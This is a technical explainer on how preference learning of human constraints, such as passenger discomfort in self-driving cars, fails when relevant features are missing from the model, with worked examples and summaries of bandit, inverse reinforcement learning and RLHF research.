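# How preference learning breaks when human constraints fall outside the assumed feature space

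## Learning what people forbid from a fixed list of features

In preference learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their judgements, usually because nobody can write it down as a formula. Most of this work concerns goals, such as which film or route a person would like best, but a smaller line of work concerns prohibitions. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car may not care which route the car takes, but will object if it passes too near a cyclist. To find the point at which passengers start to object, the software usually describes every ride with a fixed list of measurements and fits a simple model to what passengers report. An engineer chooses that list before any passenger gives feedback.

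### Features, scores and limits

A feature is a measured property of an option that the model may use, such as speed or distance. A model with d features represents each option as a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and the feature space is the set of all possible lists. The simplest model scores an option by a weighted sum of its features, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, so learning means finding the d weights.

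A linear score can still capture nonlinear effects, because a feature can itself be a curved function of the raw measurements. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) use a feature for closeness to other cars that falls off exponentially with squared distance. The score is linear in that feature, though not in the distance. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that, in a world with finitely many situations and actions, every cost function is linear if each pair of situation and action has its own feature. But d then equals the number of pairs, and what the learner finds out about one pair carries over to no other. Practical systems instead use short lists of features, which rely on a guess about what people care about.

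A reward is a score to maximize. A constraint is a limit that another score must not exceed for an option to be allowed. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer who wants the cookie with the fewest calories that at least 95% of customers still like. The calorie count determines the reward, and the manufacturer can compute it from the recipe. The constraint is that enough customers like the cookie, and checking this requires baking it and asking people.

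Leaving one feature off the list can make a constraint impossible to learn exactly. Suppose that a passenger's discomfort is s + 2z and must not exceed 1, where s is the car's speed and z its closeness to cyclists, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear model with the features s and z can reproduce this constraint exactly, with the weights 1 and 2. Its model class is called well specified, or realizable, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true function. Now suppose that the engineer listed only s. A ride with s = 0.6 and z = 0.1 has a discomfort of 0.8 and is allowed, while a ride with s = 0.6 and z = 0.3 has a discomfort of 1.2 and is forbidden. The model's input is 0.6 for both rides, so no weight reproduces the true constraint, and the model class is misspecified.

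### What people can tell a learner

Ratings are the most direct kind of feedback. A passenger scores a ride with a number or says whether it was acceptable, and the learner treats the answer as the constraint value plus noise.

Comparisons ask less of people, who only have to pick the better of two rides. To get from choices back to scores, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the chance of preferring A to B to be a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

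P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score and β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably people pick the higher-scoring option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come to pick the higher-scoring option almost every time. If a ride's score is minus its discomfort, the scores of the two rides above differ by 0.4. With β = 1 a passenger picks the gentler one about 60% of the time, and with β = 10 about 98%.

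The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so comparisons alone can rank rides but cannot locate the limit between allowed and forbidden. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, therefore also collect a label, safe or unsafe, for each option. They treat the label as one more comparison, against an imaginary option exactly at the limit. Comparisons can also miss how far apart options are. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, give the example of one good path and two bad ones, where the second bad path is only slightly worse than the first. A full set of comparisons gives the order of the three, but does not show that the gap between the good path and the first bad one is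 much larger than the gap between the two bad ones. They therefore let people sort paths into groups and state roughly how far apart the groups are.

Demonstrations are examples of acceptable behaviour, such as recordings of a careful driver. The corresponding assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which a person produces a behaviour ξ with probability proportional to exp(βR(ξ)), where R(ξ) is the behaviour's total reward. As before, a large β describes a near-perfect optimizer and β = 0 describes random behaviour. With only two available behaviours, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

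Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this model to infer prohibitions. They assume that the demonstrator's reward is known, so the model can assign a probability to every behaviour, including high-reward ones that the demonstrator never showed. Ruling out a set of behaviours raises the probability of the rest, so the constraint that best explains the data is the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration. If a driver could save time by speeding through a junction and never does, a rule against it is a good explanation. The method considers rules against particular situations, actions and listed features, and rejects any rule that even one demonstration breaks.

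Corrections are changes that people make to behaviour already under way. When a passenger presses the brake, the learner can treat the correction as a comparison, in which the passenger prefers the slowed ride to the one the car had begun.

### Finding the best allowed option

Lindner and colleagues (2022) simplify the problem enough to prove how many questions a learner needs. They call the simplified problem constrained linear best-arm identification, a name from bandit theory, which models choices as the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts.

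The learner has a finite set of options, each with a feature list x. It knows each option's reward θ·x but not its constraint value φ·x, because it does not know the weights φ. In each step it queries one option and receives its constraint value plus random noise. It must find the option with the highest reward among those with φ·x ≤ τ, where τ is the limit, using as few queries as possible. Its answer must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ such as 0.05.

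Two things make the learner's task easier. It can query forbidden options, because the trials run in a simulator and only the final recommendation has to be allowed. It also doesn't have to classify every option as allowed or forbidden. Once it has established that one option is allowed, it can ignore every option with a lower reward.

### Adaptive Constraint Learning

The algorithm that Lindner and colleagues propose, Adaptive Constraint Learning, works by elimination. It starts with every option undecided and then repeats a round of steps:

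1. Plan how to spread the next batch of queries over the options, so that the largest remaining uncertainty about any undecided option becomes as small as possible.
2. Make the queries and estimate the weights φ by least squares.
3. Compute an interval for the constraint value of each option: the estimate, plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. The multiple is large enough that, with high probability, all the intervals contain the true values.
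4. Mark an option as allowed if its whole interval lies below the limit, and as forbidden if the whole interval lies above it. Discard any option whose reward is lower than that of the best option marked as allowed.
5. Stop when no option is undecided, and return the allowed option with the highest reward. Otherwise start the next round, with a batch large enough to halve the width of the intervals.

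The algorithm saves queries in the first step. A simpler method would reduce uncertainty about all options evenly, including those plainly forbidden or plainly worse than something already known to be allowed. In one synthetic test, Lindner and colleagues added more and more features that did not affect where the limit lay. The simpler method needed more queries as features were added, while the number needed by Adaptive Constraint Learning stayed flat.

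The guarantee depends on the margin of an option, which is the distance between its true constraint value and the limit. Write m for the smallest margin of any option. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm finds the right answer within

d / m²

queries. The reason is short. Noise averages out slowly: after n queries, what remains of it is proportional to 1/√n. The queries also have to cover d directions in the feature space, and a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 says that a well-planned batch of n queries brings the squared uncertainty about every option down to at most d/n. The intervals are therefore about √(d/n) wide, and they separate every option from the limit once that width falls below m, which happens when n reaches about d/m². With nine features and a smallest margin of 0.1, the formula gives 900. With a margin of 0.01 it gives 90,000.

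No algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. If the options point in unrelated directions and all lie equally close to the limit, a query about one gives no information about the others, so the learner has to test each separately. Most problems are easier than this, and the paper also gives a tighter bound that depends on the specific problem.

All of this assumes that the constraint is linear in the given features. Step 2 relies on this assumption to estimate the values of some options from answers about others, and step 3 relies on it because the intervals allow only for noise in the answers. If part of the constraint value lies outside the features, the intervals still shrink, but not necessarily around the true value, so the proof of d/m² no longer applies.

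### Constraints against penalties in a driving simulator

The main application is a simulated three-lane highway. The options are ready-made controllers, each a sequence of 20 steering and acceleration commands. Two features describe the goals, six describe driving manners, and the ninth is a constant. The constraint puts a weight of 0.8 on closeness to other cars, 0.5 on driving backwards, 0.3 each on leaving the street and on speeding, and small weights on lane keeping and alignment. Its limit is 1. No human passenger took part. The experimenters chose these weights to represent human preferences and generated yes-or-no answers from them, so the simulated constraint is linear in the listed features by construction.

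Lindner and colleagues first asked whether constraints are a better way to store such preferences than penalties, which are terms −λφ·x added to the reward. They compared the two in three driving scenes. In the basic scene, the car should hold a target speed. In the second, the goal changes to pulling over to the right. In the third, the goal is again to hold the target speed, but three vehicles block the road.

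A penalty that worked in the basic scene failed in both of the others. It was too strong when the task was to pull over, and the car did not complete the manoeuvre. It was too weak when the road was blocked, and the car tried to squeeze between the vehicles to keep up its speed. The constrained controller needed no adjustment, pulling over safely in one scene and stopping in the other. A penalty sets an exchange rate between discomfort and reward, which becomes wrong when a new goal or different traffic changes the amount of reward at stake. This problem does not arise with a limit, which involves no exchange rate. Even when λ was retuned for each scene, the smallest value that kept the car within the limit gave less reward than the constraint did.

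This is good evidence about how to represent a preference but little about how to learn one, because both controllers used the true weights φ. A 2023 follow-up by Lindner and colleagues fills part of this gap. Their learner inferred constraints from simulated drivers turning left and right at a junction, then had to drive straight on. The inferred constraints kept the car safe, whereas penalties that standard methods inferred from the same drivers led to frequent violations, which increased when the task changed. Lindner and colleagues also prove that when two demonstrators share a constraint but pursue different goals, there may be no single penalty that explains both. Their method, too, assumes that the features are given and that costs are linear in them, and they name learning the features as future work.

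Learning from demonstrations also limits transfer. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner given safe demonstrations generally recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, such as heading for a tree too fast to stop. This set is larger than the set of failures themselves, such as positions inside the tree. A safe driver avoids both, so the demonstrations do not distinguish the two sets. The larger set depends on the brakes of the demonstrator's car, so a learner cannot simply reuse it for a car with worse brakes. The result does not apply to methods that ask people about constraint values directly.

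The 2022 experiment also measured how many queries learning takes. With the intervals that the theory prescribes, Adaptive Constraint Learning needed about 100,000 queries to find the right controller in the basic scene. That was fewer than any other method with a guarantee, but still far too many to put to people. The authors then tuned the width of the intervals by hand. With narrower intervals and a greedy variant of the algorithm, which drops the batches, picks one query at a time and keeps all its earlier data, the number fell to about 1,000.

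The tuned methods provide a real saving, but they are no longer guaranteed to find the right controller. They found it in every run down to a certain width, and below that they sometimes returned a wrong one. The experimenters could identify that width because they already knew the right controller. Someone using the method on real passengers wouldn't know it, and would have to hope that a width that worked on earlier problems works on the new one.

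### Constraint learning since 2022

Later work on bandits has mostly kept the assumption that the cost is linear in the features and relaxed others. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) also treats the reward as unknown and allows several constraints at once. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Bian and Tan, 2025) starts from a fixed number of queries and gives a method whose chance of error falls at the fastest possible exponential rate as that number grows.

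*Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) uses no features, so there is no feature list to get wrong. Its motivating example is drug discovery, where separate experiments measure potency, solubility and toxicity, and the learner chooses which experiment to run on which drug. The learner can reject a drug if it fails one test, or if a better drug is shown to pass them all. But the learner can't use results from one drug to predict another's, so the number of tests grows with the number of drugs.

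A larger body of work, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, learns from demonstrations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it as using records of experts' behavior to infer the unstated constraints they follow. Because experts can want different things, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the constraints that a group of experts shares from each member's preferences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) addresses a similar problem in learning from comparisons. It notes that most methods need someone to separate the task from the safety rules in advance. Safe RLHF, for instance, learns a reward and a constraint from different kinds of preference labels. The paper instead works with preferences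 that mix several unknown objectives.

Costs learned from comparisons can also understate rare disasters. Li and colleagues observe that safety costs tend to have a long upper tail, because one collision often leads to others. A cost function fitted with the Bradley-Terry model can rank behaviours correctly and still underestimate the average cost, making a dangerous policy appear to stay within the limit. They change the training so that behaviour labelled unsafe must score well above the limit rather than just above it, and prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail.

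The change most relevant to fixed features is the move to more flexible models. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit almost any smooth shape and estimates its uncertainty at each point. The algorithm uses that uncertainty to choose start and end points for the next demonstration, so that the demonstrator follows an unexplored stretch of the constraint's boundary. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a neural network and needs only safe demonstrations. The method first learns how the robot moves, then simulates small changes to each demonstration that would have earned more reward. Because the expert did not take these gains, the method treats the changed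 behaviour as probably forbidden.

Both methods remove the assumption that the formula is linear, but the learner is still limited by its inputs. Qiu and colleagues use a map fixed in advance to compute quantities from the robot's state, then evaluate the constraint on those quantities. Zhang and colleagues' network takes the state and the action as inputs. If the inputs neither include closeness to cyclists nor reveal it indirectly, a neural network must give the ride at 0.8 and the ride at 1.2 the same value, just as the linear model must.

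## What it means for features to miss a constraint

Misspecification means the true constraint function f* is not in the model class F, the set of functions the learner can produce by changing its parameters. This can happen because the formula is too simple for its inputs or because an input is missing. A more flexible model can fix the first problem but not the second.

### Missing inputs and formulas that are too simple

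The two rides from the earlier example show what a missing input does. The limit is 1, and the model's only feature is speed.

| Ride | Speed s (listed) | Closeness z (not listed) | Discomfort s + 2z | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | no |

If a function of speed gives both rides 1 or less, it wrongly allows ride B, and if it gives them more than 1, it wrongly forbids ride A. The best compromise is to give both rides 1.0, which is off by 0.2 for each. More generally, when two options share all their features, any model is wrong about at least one of them by at least half the difference between their true values.

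Now suppose that only speed matters, but passengers dislike going very slowly on a fast road as much as they dislike going very fast. Their discomfort at speed s is 0.2 + 20(s − 0.5)², and the model is a straight line, a + bs.

| Ride | Speed s (listed) | Discomfort | Allowed? | Closest straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 2.0 | no | 1.1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | yes | 1.1 |
| E | 0.8 | 2.0 | no | 1.1 |

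A straight line's value at 0.5 is the average of its values at 0.2 and 0.8, so a line that forbids rides C and E also forbids D. The engineer can fix this without measuring anything new, by adding (s − 0.5)² to the feature list or switching to a more flexible model.

Features are usually missing because designers overlooked them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm down because the cup should stay near the table, but the robot's features don't include distance to the table. Tracking uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot only spreads its probability over candidate objectives that are all wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) still describes it as often unrealistic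 to assume that designers specify the relevant features before deployment.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much a missing feature can matter. In their example, five cells in a row have rewards that rise from negative on the left to positive on the right. The learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell. A teacher demonstrates the best behaviour, going to the right end and moving back and forth between the last two cells. Going to the left end and moving between the first two cells gives the same feature totals, so the learner may match the demonstration perfectly on its one feature and still earn the worst rewards available.

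The teaching risk is the length of the part of the true weight vector, scaled to length 1, that the learner cannot observe. In the row of cells, it is 1, the highest possible value. For the passenger with weights 1 and 2 and a learner that observes only speed, it is 2/√5, or about 0.89. If the learner matches the teacher on every feature it observes, the remaining difference in true reward is at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature totals. The result is about rewards, but the same algebra holds for a constraint value that is linear in the features.

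In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards responses that people prefer, the reward model usually converts each response into a list of numbers and then scores the list. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the avoidable part of the reward model's training loss exactly into two terms. Only the first term measures missing features, and it comes from responses that share a list and therefore must share a score. The second comes from combined preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. For example, if two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, no scores can reproduce all three results, however good the features are.

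### Maximum and average approximation error

The approximation error ε is the largest error, over all options, of the model in the class that makes this largest error smallest:

ε = min over f in F of max over x of |f(x) − f*(x)|

It is 0.2 for rides A and B and 0.9 for rides C, D and E. A well-specified class has ε = 0. The average version is the root mean square of f(x) − f*(x) over the options in a dataset, so it depends on which options the dataset contains.

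A model's root mean square error can be much smaller than its largest error. Suppose one ride in a thousand passes right beside a cyclist, with z = 1, and z = 0 on all the others. The model f = s is exactly right on 999 rides and too low by 2 on the ride beside the cyclist. Its root mean square error is only about 0.06, but its largest error is 2, on the only ride where the cyclist matters.

A small maximum error does not guarantee a useful model either. If cyclists can appear at any speed, ε is 1 for functions of speed, and the function that achieves it is s + 1. This function is wrong by 1 on every ride and forbids the car from moving at all.

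*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) explains why theorists often prefer to measure the maximum error. Suppose one model is off by 0.1 on every option, while another is off by 1 on 1% of the options and exact on the rest. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01 on the original data, but if most later options come from that 1%, the second model is far worse. A bound on the maximum error guarantees that at least one model in the class stays accurate whatever options come up, though fitting may not select that model.

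More data does not reduce ε, because ε depends on the class and the true function. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes this point about the common design of keeping a neural network's features fixed and fitting only a linear layer on top. Fitting the layer does not show that the true scores are linear in those features.

### Wrong values and wrong boundaries

A constraint only requires the model to put each option on the correct side of the limit. In the next table, the limit is again 1.

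| Ride | True value | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 3.02 |

Model P's error is as large as 1.8, but it classifies every ride correctly. Model Q's error never exceeds 0.03, yet it wrongly forbids ride 2 and wrongly allows ride 3. A model whose error is at most e everywhere can misclassify only options with a margin of at most e, and both of those rides have margins of 0.02.

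A model class can also contain a constraint's exact boundary even if none of its models can reproduce the constraint's values. For example, if discomfort is exp(s + 2z − 1), no linear function reproduces it. But discomfort is at most 1 exactly when s + 2z is at most 1, so a linear model can separate the allowed rides from the forbidden ones without error. Whether a learner finds that boundary depends on how it fits the model.

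A learner can still choose the best option when the errors are even larger. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) gives an example with two options whose only feature is 3 for the first and 1 for the second, so the model must estimate their rewards as 3θ and θ. If the true rewards are 20 and 18, the approximation error is 8.5, over four times the difference between the options. But without noise, least squares always gives a positive θ, so the learner correctly picks the first option. This works only because the better option happens to have the larger feature value. With the rewards swapped to 18 and 20, θ is still positive and the learner always picks the wrong option.

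A model can rank options correctly and still allow one that exceeds a limit. In another of Banerjee and Gopalan's cases, the true values are 20 and 3, and θ lies between 3 and 6.7, depending on how often the learner samples each option. The ranking is correct throughout this range. If the values are treated as constraint values with a limit of 10, the first option is forbidden. But if the learner samples the second option more than 90 times as often as the first, θ falls below 3.33 and the model allows the forbidden option.

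Comparisons cannot locate the limit, and this problem is worse with language models. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* points out that adding a different amount to the modeled cost for each prompt (the text that a language model responds to) changes no preference between two responses to the same prompt. A cost model can therefore rank the responses to every prompt perfectly and still misplace the limit by a different amount for each prompt.

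### Noise and ambiguity

The error from a missing feature does not average out the way unbiased noise in people's answers does. If many passengers rate ride A with unbiased errors, their average rating approaches 0.8. Still, the two problems can look alike, and both can appear in the same data. A learner that has only speed as a feature receives answers near 0.8 and near 1.2 for the same input, and an inconsistent passenger would produce the same pattern. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can mistake misspecification for slight noise, especially when its set of candidate objectives is rich enough to explain most individual inputs fairly well.

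Ambiguity is the opposite problem, in which the class contains the true function but also others that fit the data equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this partial identifiability and analyse it separately from misspecification. The right extra data can help with ambiguity. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot has a full list of candidate features, but the demonstrations give little information about some of them. The robot describes in words what it has inferred, and the person responds with demonstrations aimed at the neglected features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses the same situation with comparison questions aimed at those features. Both methods assume the relevant feature is on the list.

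### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A learner can also have the right features but the wrong account of how preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. The learner assumes a behavioural model f, which maps a reward to the behaviour it should produce. If people have the true reward R* and behave according to g, the learner observes g(R*) and infers a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). The behavioural model is misspecified when f and g differ.

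*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which differences between a learner's model of human behaviour and people's actual behaviour are harmless. Its Boltzmann model applies to single actions, and an action's probability grows exponentially with the reward that a person could still collect after taking it. A learner that uses this model recovers a reward with the right optimal behaviour if, in every situation, people take the optimal actions most often and every other action at least sometimes. Recovering the right ranking of all behaviours requires a stricter condition. People must actually follow the Boltzmann model, though the learner may be wrong about the inverse temperature β. A learner that assumes people act perfectly optimally has no such tolerance for error.

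These conditions require an exact match, so they don't show whether a small mistake causes only a small error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, address this using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 when two rewards rank all behaviours identically, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. They prove that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor (the number γ by which people multiply a reward's weight for each step of delay), the distance between the learned and true rewards can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The same holds for slightly wrong assumptions about how actions change the world.

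This is because some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. Let Φ be any function of situations, and add γΦ(b) − Φ(a) to the reward for every move from situation a to situation b. Over a whole path discounted by γ, the added terms sum to −Φ at the starting situation, which is the same for every behaviour from that start. With a slightly different discount factor γ′, an extra (γ − γ′)Φ(b) remains at every step. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh the original reward.

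Skalse and Abate also prove that when a behavioural model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, tiny deviations in the observed behaviour can make the inferred reward completely wrong. A reward multiplied by 0.0001 and the same reward multiplied by −0.0001 are nearly equal and produce nearly the same, almost random behaviour, but they rank all behaviours in opposite orders. In their fuller analysis, they add that the proof shows this problem only for rewards very close to zero, which people are unlikely to have.

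These are all worst cases. They show that inference goes badly wrong for some reward, but not how often that happens with real people. In a 2021 experiment that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues did find that wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Limiting the learner to a small family of rewards, such as those linear in a few features, might also remove the worst cases. As Skalse and Abate note, this works only if the true reward belongs to the family, so a short feature list may protect against a wrong behavioural model but leave out features that the true reward depends on.

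A learner can also be wrong about which options people considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

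Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated people crossing grids that contained lava. The robot had the right features, and the true weights were among its candidates, so any harm came from the choices it assumed the person had. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real choices. Median regret was 0 for every kind of mistake they tried. When the assumed choices included everything the person could do, plus a better path they could not take, mean regret was 0.23. When the assumed choices also left out some of the person's real options, the mean rose to 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7.

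In the worst cases, every other path in the robot's set was better than the one the person chose. The robot then concluded that the person wanted long paths and lava, when the person wanted to avoid both. But Freedman and colleagues prove that the average harm is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each mix-up is as likely as its reverse. The figures come from toy environments with mostly random choice sets, so they are weak evidence of how common large errors are among real people.

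### Learning a different constraint

A learner can have the right features and the right model of human choice and still learn a different constraint from the one the driver has in mind. Qadri and colleagues show that a learner infers from safe demonstrations the set of states from which failure is inevitable, rather than just the failure states themselves. Control theorists call this larger set a backward reachable tube.

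Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each. The constraint learned from the less agile car resembled its tube, which was clearly larger than the obstacle. A car that is agile enough can turn away at the last moment, so its tube is almost the same as the obstacle. This may explain why earlier work, which often used agile systems, treated the learned set as the true constraint.

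A constraint learned from a very agile car therefore transfers well to other cars, but one learned from a clumsier car makes any car with different handling too cautious or leaves it with no permitted route. Which features are sufficient also depends on the constraint being learned. Position features are enough to represent where a tree is, but whether a crash is still avoidable also depends on speed and heading. A feature list can thus be well specified for the constraint the engineer has in mind but misspecified for the one the demonstrations reveal.

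### A missing feature that the data cannot show

The definitions are hardest to apply when the missing feature always varies with a listed one. Suppose the faster roads are also narrower in the town where engineers collect their data, so that z = s/2 on every ride. Discomfort is then s + 2z = 2s, and a model that uses only speed can learn it perfectly. The same model will mispredict discomfort in another town where z is not s/2.

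| Town | Speed s | Closeness z | True discomfort | Model, 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| first | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| second | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The model allows the third ride, which is forbidden, and forbids the fourth, which is allowed. Whether its class is misspecified depends on which options the maximum is taken over. ε is 0 over rides in the first town, but 1 over all combinations of speed and closeness. For a safety constraint, the relevant set is every option the system may have to judge in use, described by everything people care about.

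The usual statistical definition does not include this requirement. According to *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data* (2019), under most tests a model counts as correct if its errors average to zero over the training data. The paper requires the errors to average to zero under any distribution of the inputs. But if speed is the only input, the model 2s passes even this stricter test in the first town, because it is right at every speed. It fails only when closeness changes independently of speed, which a distribution over speeds cannot represent.

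If closeness were on the list, the problem would be ambiguity. In the first town, the weights (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4) on speed and closeness all fit every ride, so those rides can't distinguish the true pair, (1, 2), from the others. One ride from the second town would be enough to distinguish it. Without closeness on the list, the same ride can show that the model is wrong, but no weight on speed is right in both towns.

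A system that optimizes a learned score can itself change the setting, because it changes which options occur. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward that consists partly of true acceptability and partly of a spurious feature that people happened to reward in the preference data. If the two parts are related differently in use than in that data, optimizing the reward can favour unacceptable outputs that have the spurious feature. In the paper's two-point example, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

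## What the learner settles on when no setting of the model is right

A misspecified learner usually still converges, meaning that its weights approach fixed values as people give more feedback of the same kind. The model with those values is the projection, the member of the model class that fits the feedback best on average. The average covers only the options that people judged, so two engineers with the same features and passengers can end up with different constraints if they ask about different options.

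### The best fit on average

Suppose that passengers rate rides, and that each rating is the true discomfort f*(x) plus noise that averages to zero. Least squares picks the model f with the smallest average squared gap between its predictions and the ratings. As ratings accumulate, that average approaches

E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + the variance of the noise

where E is the average over the rides in the data. The noise adds the same amount for every f, so it does not affect the choice. With unlimited data, least squares therefore picks the function in the class with the smallest mean squared distance from the truth, and each kind of ride counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data.

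In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) write the usual finite-data guarantee as the error of the best model in the class plus an estimation error that shrinks as data accumulates.

The projection can differ from the model that defines the approximation error ε, because ε depends on the largest error and ignores how common each ride is. Rides A and B both have a speed of 0.6, with discomforts of 0.8 and 1.2. The model with the smallest maximum error predicts a discomfort of 1.0 for both. But if nine out of ten rides at that speed are like ride A, least squares predicts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.84 for both. Ride B then passes easily because rides like it are rare. A neural network with speed as its only input would also predict the average discomfort of the rides at each speed.

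### How a missing feature changes the other weights

The projection has a simple formula when one feature is missing. Let the true discomfort be as + bz and the model ws, where s is speed and z is closeness to cyclists. The mean squared error E[(as + bz − ws)²] is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

E[s(as + bz − ws)] = 0

Solving for w gives

w = a + b × E[sz] / E[s²]

The learned weight on speed is its true weight plus a term that statisticians call omitted-variable bias. This term is the true weight on closeness, the missing feature, multiplied by the weight speed would get in a least-squares prediction of closeness. The learned weight on speed therefore absorbs the effect of closeness to the extent that the two are correlated in the data.

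In the running example, a = 1 and b = 2. In the first town, z = s/2 on every ride, so the ratio is 0.5 and the learned weight is 2. For a controller with s = 0.5 and z = 0.5, the model predicts a discomfort of 1.0, which is just within the limit. The controller therefore passes, although its true discomfort is 1.5.

Different data would have led to different weights. The second town's figures come from the two rides used earlier, one with a speed of 0.4 and closeness of 0.5, and the other with a speed of 0.8 and closeness of 0.

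| Where the ratings come from | E[sz]/E[s²] | Learned weight | Prediction for the controller (true value 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads without cyclists | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second town | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| First town | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Roads where z always equals s | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The model in the last row predicts this controller's discomfort correctly, but it would also predict 1.5 for a ride at the same speed with no cyclist nearby, where the true discomfort is 0.5. The learner finds the true weight of speed only from data on roads without cyclists, and the resulting model is the most dangerous of the four when cyclists are nearby. The harm from a wrong weight depends partly on the density ratio, which is the largest factor by which any kind of ride is more common in use than in the data.

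### The limit for comparisons

When people compare rides instead of rating them, the learner usually fits the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make people's actual choices most probable. The projection then minimizes a different distance, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution g and a model f, it is

D(g‖f) = E[log(g(X)/f(X))]

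where the average is over outcomes X drawn from g. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a choice between two rides, if people prefer the first with probability p and the model predicts q, it becomes

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A model that uses only speed must predict q = 0.5 for rides A and B. D is then 0.02 if β = 1. If β = 10, passengers choose ride A almost every time, and D is 0.60.

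Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derives the limit. With more data, the average log-likelihood of a model f approaches E[log f(X)], which equals E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f), where g is the true distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term does not depend on f, so maximizing the likelihood means minimizing the divergence. If the model assumes normal noise of fixed variance, D is proportional to the squared gap between the true and predicted means, so the result is again least squares.

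The classical source, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982), gives conditions under which the argument is rigorous. It shows that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the right value for a particular parameter. The standard significance tests are no longer valid.

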